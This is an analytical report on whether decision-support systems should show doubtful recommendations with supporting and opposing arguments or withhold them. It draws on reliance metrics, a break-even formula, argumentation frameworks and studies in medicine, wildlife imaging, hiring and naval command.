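# Giving arguments or withholding advice: how a decision-support system can handle recommendations it doubts

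## The problem, the two strategies and a way to compare them

A decision-support system is software that takes in the facts of a case and gives a recommendation to a person, who makes the final decision. Hospitals use such systems in diagnosis, screening programmes use them to read mammograms, and courts use them to estimate the risk that an offender will be rearrested. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) points out that designers typically build these systems to answer every time, and some of the answers are bound to be poor. In this report, a recommendation is doubtful if the system has grounds to treat it as possibly wrong, or if the particular user is likely to handle it badly. A system can deal with a doubtful recommendation in two broad ways. Under argumentation, it shows the recommendation with reasons for it and,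 in the fuller form, reasons against it. Under withholding, also called censoring, suppressing or abstaining, it has a recommendation but does not show it.

When a patient arrives in hospital short of breath, with acute respiratory failure, the common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The patient may have any combination of these or none. Pneumonia is treated with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease with steroids. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 259 clinicians on cases like this. The system in the experiment uses the chest X-ray, laboratory results, vital signs and demographics to score each cause from 0 to 100, with 50 as the cut-off for a positive diagnosis.

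Suppose a patient's pneumonia score is 56 (an invented number), and the clinician, after reading the file, was inclined to rule pneumonia out. The screen can show the score alone, show it with the findings for and against pneumonia, or replace it with a line of text, which in the experiment read "the model defers to you". If the patient has pneumonia, a clinician who never sees the score, or who sees it and dismisses it, may send him away without antibiotics. If he doesn't, a clinician who defers to the score will treat him unnecessarily.

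### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

The score can be right or wrong, and the clinician can follow or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice that would have improved the decision is under-reliance. The other two outcomes, following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, are the desired ones.

The words about improving the decision matter, because advice can change a decision only where the user was going to decide otherwise. If clinician and system both arrive at pneumonia, nobody can tell from the result whether she relied on anything. Researchers who want to observe reliance therefore tend to ask for the user's own decision, then show the advice, then ask for a final decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives names to what can happen when the first decision and the advice differ:

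| User's first decision | Advice | What the user does | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Stays | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Stays | Correct self-reliance |

Not all studies count over-reliance this way. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten used an older count, in which any wrong decision that matches wrong advice is over-reliance, even if the user had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Ten others looked only at disagreements, as the table does, and two used a scheme based on how far the technology dominates the user. An over-reliance rate of 40% can therefore mean different things in different studies.

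Another, more basic objection to grading reliance by outcomes is that it can penalize sensible decisions. Suppose that in cases of a certain kind the advice is right four times in five and the user's own hunch is right half the time. If she follows the advice and it turns out to be wrong, outcome-based measures count this as over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose defining reliance as the probability that the user follows the AI when the two disagree. Over-reliance is then a level of reliance above that of a rational decision-maker with the same information. This definition is better for judging a user's general policy, but the outcome-based terms remain useful for single decisions and most experiments report them, so a reader needs both.

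Trust is the user's belief about how good the advice is, whereas reliance is what she does with it. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 300 people judge whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about four of them. The participants' answers to a trust questionnaire afterwards correlated only weakly with how much they had relied on the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists other influences on reliance, including saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk. A clinician at the end of a night shift, for example, may accept a score she doubts. Higher scores on a trust questionnaire are therefore not enough to show that a design improves decisions.

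### What a designer decides when choosing to withhold

"Withholding" covers a family of policies, and two policies in that family can affect users quite differently. Wolczynski and colleagues distinguish the abstention policy, which determines when the system gives no advice, from the regime, which is what users hear about that policy and then experience as the system advises in some cases and not in others. They argue that users experience only the regime. An engineer can therefore work on improving the policy for years without knowing how the regime affects users.

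A system that withholds advice can withhold its recommendation, its reasons or both. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, some participants saw highlighted words or similar examples without a prediction of whether the review was genuine, while others saw the prediction as well. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) later reanalysed this experiment. A system can also show a recommendation without reasons. When a case calls for several judgments, the system can withhold only some of them. In the respiratory experiment, for example, it might hide the pneumonia score but still show the clinician the scores for heart failure and lung disease.

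Withholding can be announced, where the system tells the user that it has held advice back, or silent, where it does not. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, showed that a designer can vary this independently of whether the prediction appears. They asked 198 people whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The AI would have deferred to a human on all of these photographs. Some came with no message, some with a note that the AI had deferred, some with the AI's prediction alone, and some with both the note and the prediction. In the last combination, the system admits that it is unsure but still gives its guess, which is already partly a form of argumentation.

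Silently withholding advice is also risky, because users can mistake the absence of advice for an all-clear. The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a standard definition of automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's signals instead of searching for information oneself. The definition covers commission errors, in which people follow a wrong directive, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Withholding a wrong recommendation prevents a commission error, but it may lead to an omission error if users have come to expect a flag whenever something is wrong.

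Users can also infer more from a missing message than the designer intended. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated a scheme in which the AI removes mammograms that it confidently classes as normal. The radiologist receives the rest, both those the AI finds suspicious and those it is unsure about, without the AI's classifications. A radiologist who knows the rules can infer that the AI did not confidently class the examinations she receives as normal. This inference is easy when normal labels are common. In the German screening programme that Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the AI tagged 56.7% of 461,818 examinations as normal, so the absence of a tag is a hint.

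Withheld advice may or may not be available on request. A designer can hide the recommendation behind a button, delay it, or release it only once the user has committed to an answer. Spillner and colleagues list all three among the methods earlier researchers proposed for making people think before they accept advice. With a button, how much advice is withheld depends on how often users ask for it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants asked for AI advice substantially less often when money depended on their answers.

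The system also needs a trigger, a condition that makes it hold back. The most familiar trigger is the system's own uncertainty. In a simple version used by Bondi and colleagues, an AI gave each photograph a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of an animal and handed over to people every photograph whose score fell between two thresholds. The researchers tried the possible pairs of thresholds and kept the one that made human and AI together most accurate on past data, subject to a cap on how many photographs went to people. They settled on handing over 1%. The trigger did select photographs that were harder for the AI, which was right on 57.7% of those it handed over and 97.8% of those it kept.

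A trigger of this kind is only as good as the system's confidence scores. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses the term metacognitive sensitivity for how well these scores separate the system's right predictions from its wrong ones. It shows in a mathematical model that people can do better with a less accurate AI if its metacognitive sensitivity is higher. A system that assigns high confidence to its wrong predictions will show advice it should have withheld, and changing the thresholds will not fix this.

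Other triggers for withholding advice depend on the user. A system may hold back because it expects her to misuse the advice, for example by deferring to it on cases she would have got right alone, or because it expects her to decide correctly without it. Wolczynski and colleagues cite learned policies of both sorts, including one that adapts to the individual decision-maker's strengths. These policies may withhold advice the system is confident in, so a user who takes every silence as a sign of doubt will misread them.

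### When showing advice beats silence

A model by Berger and colleagues gives us a precise way to compare which strategy leads to more correct decisions. They developed it to explain why, across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, people benefited less from AI advice than they might have. Their own remedy is to collect human and AI judgments separately and combine them. The model borrows from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how well someone tells a signal from noise. Here, the signal is correct advice and the noise is incorrect advice.

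The model needs four quantities. Let pH be the accuracy of the user working alone and pAI the accuracy of the system. The hit rate, HR, is the share of cases in which a user who was wrong switches to correct advice. The false-alarm rate, FAR, is the share in which a user who was right switches to wrong advice. For decisions with two options, the accuracy of a user who sees the advice is

**pH·pAI + pH·(1 − pAI)·(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)·pAI·HR**

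The first term covers cases where both the user and the system are right, so the user has no reason to change their answer. The second covers cases where the user is right, the system is wrong and the user keeps their answer. The third covers cases where the user is wrong, the system is right and the user switches to the system's answer. When both are wrong, they agree on the wrong answer, so advice cannot help.

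A user who gets no advice, and who decides as she would have decided alone, is right with probability pH. That can also be written as pH·pAI + pH·(1 − pAI). Subtracting it from the formula leaves the effect of showing the advice:

**(1 − pH)·pAI·HR − pH·(1 − pAI)·FAR**

This is the share of decisions that the advice rescues, less the share that it spoils. Showing advice beats silence when the difference is above zero, and dividing through gives the condition

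**HR / FAR > pH·(1 − pAI) / ((1 − pH)·pAI)**

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio, the odds that the user is right divided by the odds that the system is right. If the two are equally accurate, the ratio is 1, and any ability to tell good advice from bad makes advice worth showing. If the system is more accurate, the ratio falls below 1, and even a user who accepts all of its advice benefits. If the user is more accurate, she has to tell good advice from bad to benefit, and the wider the gap in accuracy, the better she has to be at it. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* reports a simulation that fits this pattern. Suppressing predictions helped the collaboration when the human performed better, and keeping them was preferable when the machine did.

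The ratio should use the accuracies on the doubtful cases. A system that is very accurate overall may do no better than a coin flip on the cases where it might withhold advice, as the Serengeti figures suggest.

In an invented example, the user is right in 60% of the doubtful cases and the system in 50%. Out of 100 such cases, both are right in 30, both are wrong in 20, only the user is right in 30, and only the system is right in 20. The break-even ratio is 30/20, or 1.5. The table compares silence with three ways of showing the advice, each with made-up rates.

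| What the user sees | HR | FAR | HR/FAR | Decisions rescued | Decisions spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Bare advice | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 12 | 15 | 57% |
| Arguments that help discrimination | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 14 | 9 | 65% |
| Arguments that merely persuade | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 16 | 21 | 55% |

Advice without arguments leads to worse decisions here than no advice, and adding arguments can make those decisions better or even worse. The persuasive arguments have the highest hit rate in the table, meaning that users accept good advice most often, but they lead to the worst decisions. Hit rate alone is therefore not enough to compare the designs.

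Berger and colleagues use two further measures, discrimination and response bias. Discrimination, d′, is z(HR) − z(FAR), where z converts a proportion to the matching point on a standard normal curve. It is zero for a user who cannot tell good advice from bad. Response bias, c, is −½·[z(HR) + z(FAR)], and it is negative for a user who leans towards accepting advice. In the example, d′ is about 0.25 with bare advice and about 0.32 with the persuasive arguments, so by this measure users who hear the persuasive arguments are slightly better at telling good advice from bad. They still make worse decisions, because their bias moves from −0.13 to −0.68 and they defer more often to an adviser who is less accurate than they are. The helpful arguments raise d′ to about 1.05, with no bias in either direction.

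The scheme of Guo and colleagues leads to a similar diagnosis. It splits the shortfall in a user's performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose the file contains enough information to settle each of the 50 disagreements in the example, so that a perfect user would be right in 80 of the 100 cases. Users who see bare advice follow it in 27 disagreements. Someone who followed it equally often but picked the best occasions would be right in 73 cases, so these users lose 7 points by following it too often and 16 by following it in the wrong cases. Users who hear the persuasive arguments follow the advice in 37 disagreements, and their corresponding losses are 17 and 8 points. The two groups need different remedies, even though their final accuracies are only two points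 apart.

Over the ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that real users who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer in 34% of the cases in which it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases in which it was wrong. That is a hit rate of 0.34 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, a ratio of 1.7. In the invented example, these rates would correct 6.8 decisions and spoil 6, for a final accuracy of 60.8%, slightly better than withholding the advice. But people who switch this rarely are hardly affected by what the system shows them, so the choice between showing and withholding matters less for them. The figures also come from ordinary cases, on which the AI was right 77% of the time, and people may respond to doubtful advice at different rates.

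The rates are also not always easy to observe, because they depend on what the user would have decided without the advice. A researcher knows this directly only if the user said so beforehand. For some of their datasets, Berger and colleagues had to infer the rates by comparing a group that saw advice with one that did not.

### What the comparison takes for granted

The formula treats the user's errors as independent of the system's, meaning that the user is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the system is. This is often false, because photographs that are hard for a machine tend to be hard for a person too. In Bondi and colleagues' study, when participants saw photographs without the AI's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of those the AI had classified correctly but only 50.5% of those it had got wrong.

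The derivation still holds when the user and the system share errors, provided pH·(1 − pAI) is replaced by the actual share of cases in which the user is right and the system wrong, and (1 − pH)·pAI by the actual share in which the system is right and the user wrong. Shared errors shrink both quantities by the same amount, so their ratio moves further from 1. For a user who is more accurate than the system, this raises the break-even ratio. In the Serengeti experiment the AI was right on exactly half the photographs, because the researchers had balanced the set that way, and participants without any message were right on 58.4%. If their errors were independent, the break-even ratio would be about 1.4. Because the errors overlap, it is about 1.5, as in the invented example. Advice fell short of that ratio. Showing the AI's bare prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on the photographs it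 had right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had wrong, a net loss of nearly two points over the whole set.

The quality of the trigger can also bias an experiment towards one strategy before it starts. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction and a few right ones, so only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. Clinicians working alone were right about 62% of the time on these judgments. If errors are independent, these figures give a break-even ratio of about 13, which is too high for any plausible explanation to make the advice worth showing. A real system would not have the true diagnoses, so it would withhold many correct predictions as well as wrong ones.

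The formula also counts every mistake the same, which is often wrong in medicine. Jabbour and colleagues note that for acute respiratory failure, leaving a condition untreated may do more harm than treating one that is absent. A more accurate strategy could therefore do more harm. The formula leaves out the time users spend reading arguments, and it ignores how the system's behavior in doubtful cases might affect the way people treat its advice in other cases. Wolczynski and colleagues warn that a user who reacts badly when a system withholds advice may become less receptive to the advice it does give, which could cancel some or all of the benefit.

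The assumption most relevant to withholding is that a user who gets no advice does as well as she would have done alone. Simulations of withholding usually assume this because, for cases in which the AI would have withheld advice, they reuse decisions that people made without any AI. The 60% value for silence in the example depends entirely on this assumption. Jabbour and colleagues tested it and found that it did not fully hold. Clinicians who read that the model deferred to them left more conditions untreated than they had without any AI.

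## The case for showing doubtful advice with arguments

Withholding a doubtful recommendation discards whatever it was worth. The case for argumentation starts from that loss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that on doubtful cases the pneumonia score is right for 65% of patients with the disease and 65% of those without it. A clinician who puts the chance of pneumonia at 40% would rule it out without the score. A positive score multiplies her odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, which raises the chance to 55%. If the two mistakes, treating a healthy patient and missing a sick one, are equally bad, she should now treat. A colleague who started at 20% would end at 32% and should still rule it out. Weak advice is therefore most useful to people who are close to undecided, and the system usually cannot identify them.

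If the score were right only half the time, the multiplier would be 1 and neither clinician would learn anything from the bare score. Reasons can still help then if they let users tell good advice from bad, as in the previous section's invented example.

By a standard result in decision theory, free information cannot make a perfectly rational person worse off on average, because she can always ignore it. Real people can't always tell when to ignore it, as the Serengeti experiment showed. So the case for showing doubtful advice depends on whether the accompanying arguments help people decide when to set it aside.

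### The parts of an argument

To find a weakness in a recommendation, a user needs to see what it rests on. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided an argument into six parts, and Irandoust and Benaskeur, in *Argumentation-based Decision Support in Naval Command & Control*, use his scheme as the starting point for a system that defends its advice to naval officers. Applied to the patient with a pneumonia score of 56, it might look like this:

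| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | The patient has pneumonia |
| Data | Gives the facts behind the claim | The X-ray shows a shadow low in the right lung |
| Warrant | Licenses the step from data to claim | In a breathless patient, such a shadow usually means infection |
| Backing | Supports the warrant if someone challenges it | Past cases with confirmed diagnoses |
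| Qualifier | Indicates how strong the claim is | Slightly more likely than not |
| Rebuttal | Names an exception that would defeat the claim | Unless the shadow is fluid from heart failure |

A clinician who sees only the score gets the claim and a rough qualifier. The other parts of the argument give her something to check against what she knows. She may remember an older scan with the same shadow, which makes it a scar. The system cannot correct itself because it has only today's X-ray, but she can reject its data without knowing how the model works. She can also catch a plain mistake. If the screen marks the outline of a pacemaker as the shadow, she knows at once to disregard the score.

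This kind of checking works only if the displayed reasons are the ones that produced the recommendation. If a system computes a score by one method and generates a plausible justification by another, the clinician may find the justification sound even though the score is wrong for a reason the screen doesn't show.

### Deciding between conflicting arguments

Toulmin's scheme describes a single argument. When several arguments conflict, a system needs a rule for deciding which ones to accept. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a simple way to represent the problem. His frameworks leave out the content of the arguments and keep only a set of arguments and a record of which attacks which, so each framework can be drawn as a graph with arguments as points and attacks as arrows.

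Take three arguments about the same patient:

- **A:** The patient has pneumonia, because the X-ray shows a shadow in the lung.
- **B:** The shadow is fluid from heart failure, so it is no evidence of pneumonia.
- **C:** A blood test for strain on the heart came back low, so heart failure is unlikely.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Say that a set of arguments defends an argument if the set attacks everything that attacks it. Let F(S) be all the arguments that a set S defends. To find the accepted arguments, start with the empty set and apply F until nothing changes:

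**F(∅) = {C}**

**F({C}) = {A, C}**

**F({A, C}) = {A, C}**

Nothing attacks C, so it is accepted first. C then defeats B, the only objection to A, so A is accepted too. Logicians call the resulting set, {A, C}, the grounded extension. Using it is the most cautious of several ways to choose which arguments to accept.

Now suppose the clinician knows that the patient is severely obese, which is missing from the file. Obesity can lower the result of this blood test, so she adds this fact as argument D, which attacks C. The calculation now accepts D first, rejects C, accepts B and rejects A. She can see how the fact she added removed the support for the recommendation.

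Some conflicts have no such solution. If one argument for pneumonia and one against it attack each other and nothing else bears on either, the grounded extension is empty and both stay undecided. Showing both arguments as undecided is a natural way to present a doubtful recommendation, because the clinician sees that the evidence conflicts and where a further fact would resolve it. She would learn neither from a message that the model defers to her.

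In older systems, experts and programmers wrote the arguments by hand, but language models can now write them. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web-based system for questions with two possible answers. It combines language models with formal argumentation so that people can inspect and contest a decision. The approach aims to give explanations that are faithful to the decision, which justifications written afterwards are not.

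### Weighting evidence by its source

This basic kind of graph treats every attack as equally effective, but a commander would not give a paid informer the same weight as his own scouts. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2011) developed a formal system that links the grounds of each argument to whoever supplied them, and Parsons, Sklar and colleagues demonstrated a prototype, ArgTrust, on a military decision. Trust here means the user's trust in a source of evidence, not in the system's advice.

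*Employing Argumentation to Support Human Decision Making*, by Salvit, Li and colleagues, describes how the software represents an argument as a pair (G, p). Here p is the conclusion and G, the grounds, is a consistent set of facts and rules that leads to p and contains nothing superfluous. Two arguments rebut each other if one concludes p and the other not-p. An argument undermines another if it contradicts one of the other's grounds. The user rates her trust in each source from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and the program can estimate her trust in a source she doesn't know from the ratings that link her to it through other people. When arguments conflict, these ratings help settle which one wins.

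Their worked example concerns a raid to capture a wanted man who may be in a mountain village. Drone images appear to show campfires, which suggest enemy fighters, and fighters suggest that the man is there. Together with the default assumption that missions are safe, this gives an argument for going ahead. Informers then say that there are a great many fighters, which challenges the assumption of safety. But informers are paid and have a motive to invent things, so the user trusts them little and the argument for the raid survives. Then a reconnaissance team reports a large number of vehicles in the village, which also points to many fighters. The user trusts the team highly, so the same objection now defeats the argument for the raid.

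Users can change a rating and see what happens to the conclusion. A commander who thinks the informers are more reliable than their reputation suggests can test whether that would be enough to stop the raid. If it would, he knows to investigate how reliable they are. But mistaken ratings also affect the conclusion, so a user who wrongly distrusts the scouts will get a well-ordered argument for a dangerous mission.

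### What happened when people used it

Salvit and colleagues tested ArgTrust on 22 people: six psychology students, seven computer science students and nine technical employees of an engineering company. After a short training exercise about whether to take a train or a taxi to the airport, the participants read a longer scenario that cast them as intelligence analysts in an invented country after an earthquake. They had to decide which of two militias, the Reds or the Lions, was encouraging more violence against the government. The army had encountered many violent incidents involving the Reds and fewer involving the Lions. But scouts had seen many vehicles outside the Lions' headquarters, and paid informers among the Lions spoke of orders to step up attacks.

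The participants first decided without help and explained why. They then went through the same scenario with the software, which let them adjust trust ratings and explore the argument graph, and decided again. The session took about an hour. The researchers recorded both decisions and asked participants to rate, out of ten, how well they understood the scenario and how hard they found it to analyse.

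Five of the 22 participants changed their decision. Average understanding rose from 7.9 to 8.6 among the computer science students and from 6.9 to 7.2 among the employees, but fell from 7.8 to 7 among the psychology students. Across the three groups, nine people reported better understanding. The paper puts the number who reported worse understanding at seven, but its counts for the three groups add up to four. Seven people found the task less demanding with the software and eight found it more demanding. Among the psychology students, average difficulty rose from 5.1 to 7.

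Salvit and colleagues take the five changed decisions as a sign that the graphs helped people see things they had missed. That may be right, but everyone was also looking at the problem for the second time, which can change minds without any software. A comparison group that reread the text for the same length of time would have separated the two effects. The study also doesn't report which militia was the correct answer, so it is impossible to tell whether the changed decisions were improvements or mistakes. For the same reason, the hit rate and false-alarm rate needed to compare this strategy with withholding advice can't be calculated.

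The sample is also small. With five changes among 22 people, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would change their decision is about 10% to 43%. Salvit and colleagues suggest that non-technical users may need more training, but the groups differed in other ways (all six psychology students were women, for example), and six people are too few to support much of a conclusion about a profession. Above all, nobody in the study had advice withheld from them, so the results cannot show whether withholding it would have served these people better or worse.

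Introne and Iandoli (2014), in *Improving Decision-making Performance through Argumentation*, measured whether decisions got better, which the ArgTrust study did not. They built a program called Pendo, which helps people weigh pieces of evidence about the housing market and combines them by calculation. With minimal training, people who used Pendo predicted market trends better on average than people without it. Performance without the tool did not predict performance with it, and Introne and Iandoli infer that using the tool requires quite different skills. A hospital therefore could not assume that its best diagnosticians would be the best at using arguments. Because Pendo supports a person's own reasoning about evidence, its success only indirectly supports showing a recommendation that the system doubts.

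Some of the benefit might come from how the arguments are displayed. *On the Visualisation of Argumentation Graphs to Support Text Interpretation* (2023) compared graphs with ordinary text. More participants liked the graphs, but the two formats led to comparable results. A display that people prefer may therefore not change their judgment.

### Answering an operator's objections

ArgTrust's users have time to explore, but Irandoust and Benaskeur designed their naval system for officers who must decide quickly which incoming threats to engage and in what order. They worry about "expectation failure", in which the system's recommendation differs from the one the operator expected. The system can check many more constraints than an operator can keep in mind at once, so they will sometimes disagree because the operator has overlooked something. An operator who is under stress and accountable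 for the result may reject a recommendation he doesn't understand.

Suppose two missiles are approaching and B is more dangerous than A. The operator expects to deal with B first. The system compares the two orders by multiplying engageability scores, which measure how many feasible options the ship has against each target:

**score(B, then A) = score(B now) × score(A after engaging B)**

If the ship engages B first, A will enter a blind zone of the radar that guides the ship's missiles before the ship can engage it, which makes the second factor, and so the product, zero. If the ship engages A first, B will still be within the radar's coverage afterwards, and the product is positive. The system therefore recommends engaging A first. In Toulmin's terms, the recommendation is the claim, the assessment of the two missiles is the data, and the blind zone is the warrant. The rebuttal is that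 this order would be wrong if the ship had a much lower chance of destroying A than B.

Irandoust and Benaskeur think Toulmin's scheme is still not enough for an operator who disagrees, because it takes no account of what the listener believes. They add a cycle of argument, objection and response. While the system looks for a solution, it stores the constraints that other solutions would violate and uses them to prepare answers to objections. It treats rules of engagement and a lack of ammunition as fixed, so if one of them rules out the operator's plan, the system shows that constraint and the discussion ends. It treats blind zones and busy radars as things somebody might change, so it prepares for the operator to ask why nobody has.

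In one of their examples, the system advises against engaging a target. It first gives two reasons: the target is in the blind zone of the only free radar, and the other radar is tracking something else. It gives further reasons one at a time, and only if the operator keeps objecting. If he proposes to wait until the target leaves the blind zone, the system can reply that by then the target will also be out of the weapon's range. If he proposes to turn the ship, it might reply that there isn't time, or that the turn would put more dangerous targets into the blind zone.

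This is a plausible way to fit an argument into very little time, but Irandoust and Benaskeur describe a design and report no test with operators. The design also suits advice that is right but surprising better than advice that may be wrong. If the system has a missile's position wrong, its prepared replies will rest on the same error, and an operator who objected for a good reason will get a fluent argument for mistaken advice.

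### Reasons for one side or for both

The naval system raises objections only to answer them. Its purpose is to persuade, so it is a sophisticated form of one-sided justification. Two-sided argumentation also shows the objections that the system cannot answer. In terms of Dung's graphs, a one-sided display contains the recommended conclusion and the arguments that defend it, and a two-sided display adds the undefeated attackers.

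Whether a system gives reasons on one side or both matters most when its recommendation is doubtful. Reasons only in favor of the advice make it more attractive whether it is right or wrong, so they can raise the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together, as the persuasive arguments did in the invented table of the previous section. Reasons for and against the advice give the user a chance to judge when to accept it and when to reject it. If the system identifies a strong objection to its own recommendation but leaves it out, the user lacks the information needed to catch an error.

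The reasons against a system's advice can be part of how it reaches that advice, so it doesn't have to invent them for the sake of balance. Salvit and colleagues cite work by John Fox and others in which a system built arguments for and against each option and then combined them, in the simplest version by counting. Its decisions rivalled those of probabilistic models in accuracy. A system like this already has the arguments on both sides, and they are the real basis of what it recommends.

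Naveed, Donkers and Ziegler, in *Argumentation-Based Explanations in Recommender Systems*, compared one-sided and two-sided explanations. They asked 60 students, in three groups of 20, to choose digital cameras from a list of five recommendations. The first group read that the cameras were the top-rated ones. The second read only positive reasons, referring to the user's own preferences and those of similar users. The third read reasons for and against each camera, arranged on Toulmin's model. Students in the third group rated the explanations, the amount of information and their overall satisfaction higher than those in the first, and were more inclined to use the system.

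The advantage over the group given only positive reasons was much less clear. It was statistically significant only for the rating of the explanations, and only after the analysis accounted for how much people rely on intuition. The two-sided version also included more material, such as photographers' reviews, so the criticisms may not have been what people liked. The students rated how much they accepted the system, and these ratings don't show whether they became better at rejecting a bad suggestion. Later experiments that measured the accuracy of decisions are relevant to that question.

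### Winning over someone who distrusts good advice

The danger discussed so far has mostly been over-reliance, but some users rely on the system too little. Withholding advice can't help them, because they weren't going to follow it anyway. It also denies them a chance to find out that there was a good reason for it.

*Adaptive Support for Human-Computer Teams* (van Maanen, 2010) reports a study, conducted with Kees van Dongen and Lisette de Koning, of why people under-rely on decision aids. The researchers had 79 students predict whether the next number in a sequence would be 1, 2 or 3. The sequence repeated the pattern 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, but a tenth of it was altered at random so that nobody could master it completely. A decision aid that was right about 70% of the time also made predictions. After 40 practice trials, the students completed two blocks of 100 trials and learned the correct answer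 each time. Forty students made their own prediction before seeing the aid's and could then revise it, while the other 39 saw the aid's prediction first. None of the students saw how the aid reached its predictions.

Although the students who predicted first thought the aid was right 63% of the time and they were right 48.5% of the time, they followed the aid in only 52% of the cases where they disagreed with it. Their own predictions were right roughly 52% of the time, a little more often than they thought. If their errors were independent of the aid's, the break-even ratio was about 0.47, so they would have done better to accept all of its advice.

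Students tended to reject the aid's advice more often when they found its way of deciding harder to understand than their own. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated their own way of deciding as fairly understandable (0.64 on average) and the aid's as rather hard to understand (−0.93). A regression related how often they stuck to their own prediction in a disagreement to three of their answers. The standardized coefficients were 0.32 for relative trust (the gap between how reliable they thought themselves and the aid), 0.28 for relative understandability (the same kind of gap for understanding), and −0.29 for felt responsibility for the outcome. Together the three explained 38% of the variation in reliance.

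Students who understood their own reasoning better than the aid's tended to keep their own answer, even after the analysis allowed for how reliable they thought each was. This fits an explanation that van Maanen and his colleagues take from earlier research on advice. People know the reasons for their own opinion but usually don't know an adviser's, so their own opinion seems better supported. If that is correct, showing the system's reasons should make its advice seem better supported, which an accurate recommendation without reasons would not do.

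The experiment cannot confirm that prediction, because it measured how well people felt they understood the aid but did not vary how much of its reasoning they could see. People who preferred their own answers for another reason might have said afterwards that the aid was hard to understand. The statistics are also weaker than they look, because the analysis appears to count each student's two blocks as separate observations. Van Maanen recommends that designers make an aid's reasoning available and understandable. The experiment did not do this, but its results are a good reason to try it.

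Showing the reasons against a recommendation may also help users interpret the aid's errors. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy by about seven points, and a second block of practice did not correct this, though they became better at judging their own accuracy. They were also less likely to attribute the aid's errors than their own to temporary or uncontrollable causes. If a system shows where its evidence is limited, the user has an explanation for a failure before it happens. She may then discount its advice in similar cases and still take it seriously elsewhere. Van Maanen cites earlier work in which explaining why an aid might be mistaken increased people's trust in it.

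### Keeping the decision with the person who answers for it

A clinician cannot weigh a score she never sees, and she did not choose the rule that hid it. If the patient turns out to have had pneumonia, she will have to explain a decision that the hospital's software helped to shape by withholding the score. When she can see the recommendation and the reasons for and against it, she can say what she rejected and why. This makes the decision more fully hers, even if it is wrong, and many people would think she is owed that if she is to take the blame.

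The evidence on how responsibility affects reliance is mixed. Irandoust and Benaskeur expect an operator who feels responsible to be wary of advice he doesn't understand. Van Maanen's students followed conflicting advice more often when they felt more responsible, and he attributes this to their being more willing to make the effort of changing their minds. Both could be true, since the students had little to lose and their aid was usually better than they were.

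Arguments also leave some control with their designer, who decides which facts count as evidence and how they connect. A user may accept that structure without noticing that someone chose it. One participant in the ArgTrust study was bothered by getting instructions from a tool on how to simplify a complex problem, and doubted that it could account for all the subtleties. That person could at least see the simplification and object to it, whereas a user who receives no advice can object only to the lack of it.

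## The case for withholding doubtful advice

A clinician who has seen a pneumonia score can decide to ignore it, but she can't judge the patient as if she had never seen it. A wrong score may draw her attention to the findings that fit it and away from those that don't. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, in which people start from a value they have seen and adjust too little. If users are bad at resisting wrong recommendations, a system with grounds to doubt its advice does better to withhold it.

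Even a user who recognizes that advice is weak loses time reading and weighing it, and she may take the next recommendation less seriously. She may be more attentive to a system that advises only when it has something useful to offer.

### The harm that wrong advice does

Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, ran five experiments with 1,403 participants to test how well people dismiss wrong advice. The participants played recruiters looking for a head of quality management at a car company. Each read 16 two-page CVs and judged whether the candidates met a list of criteria, which half of them did. A control group got no advice. The rest saw a verdict on each CV, said to come from a prescreening by software or, for some groups in the first two experiments, by a new colleague. The verdict was right for three-quarters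 of the CVs. The researchers chose at random which CVs got a wrong verdict, so the wrong advice was not concentrated on harder cases.

| Experiment | Correct with no advice | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Break-even accuracy of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: students, 45 seconds per CV | 68.2% | 72.7% | 57.6% | 70% |
| 1b: personnel staff, 45 seconds | 68.2% | 71.4% | 55.9% | 79% |
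| 2a: students, 60 seconds, heatmaps for some | 70.6% | 78.4% | 61.1% | 55% |
| 2b: students, no time limit, heatmaps for some | 72.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% | 71% |
| 2c: students, bar charts for some | 72.0% | 76.9% | 63.0% | 65% |

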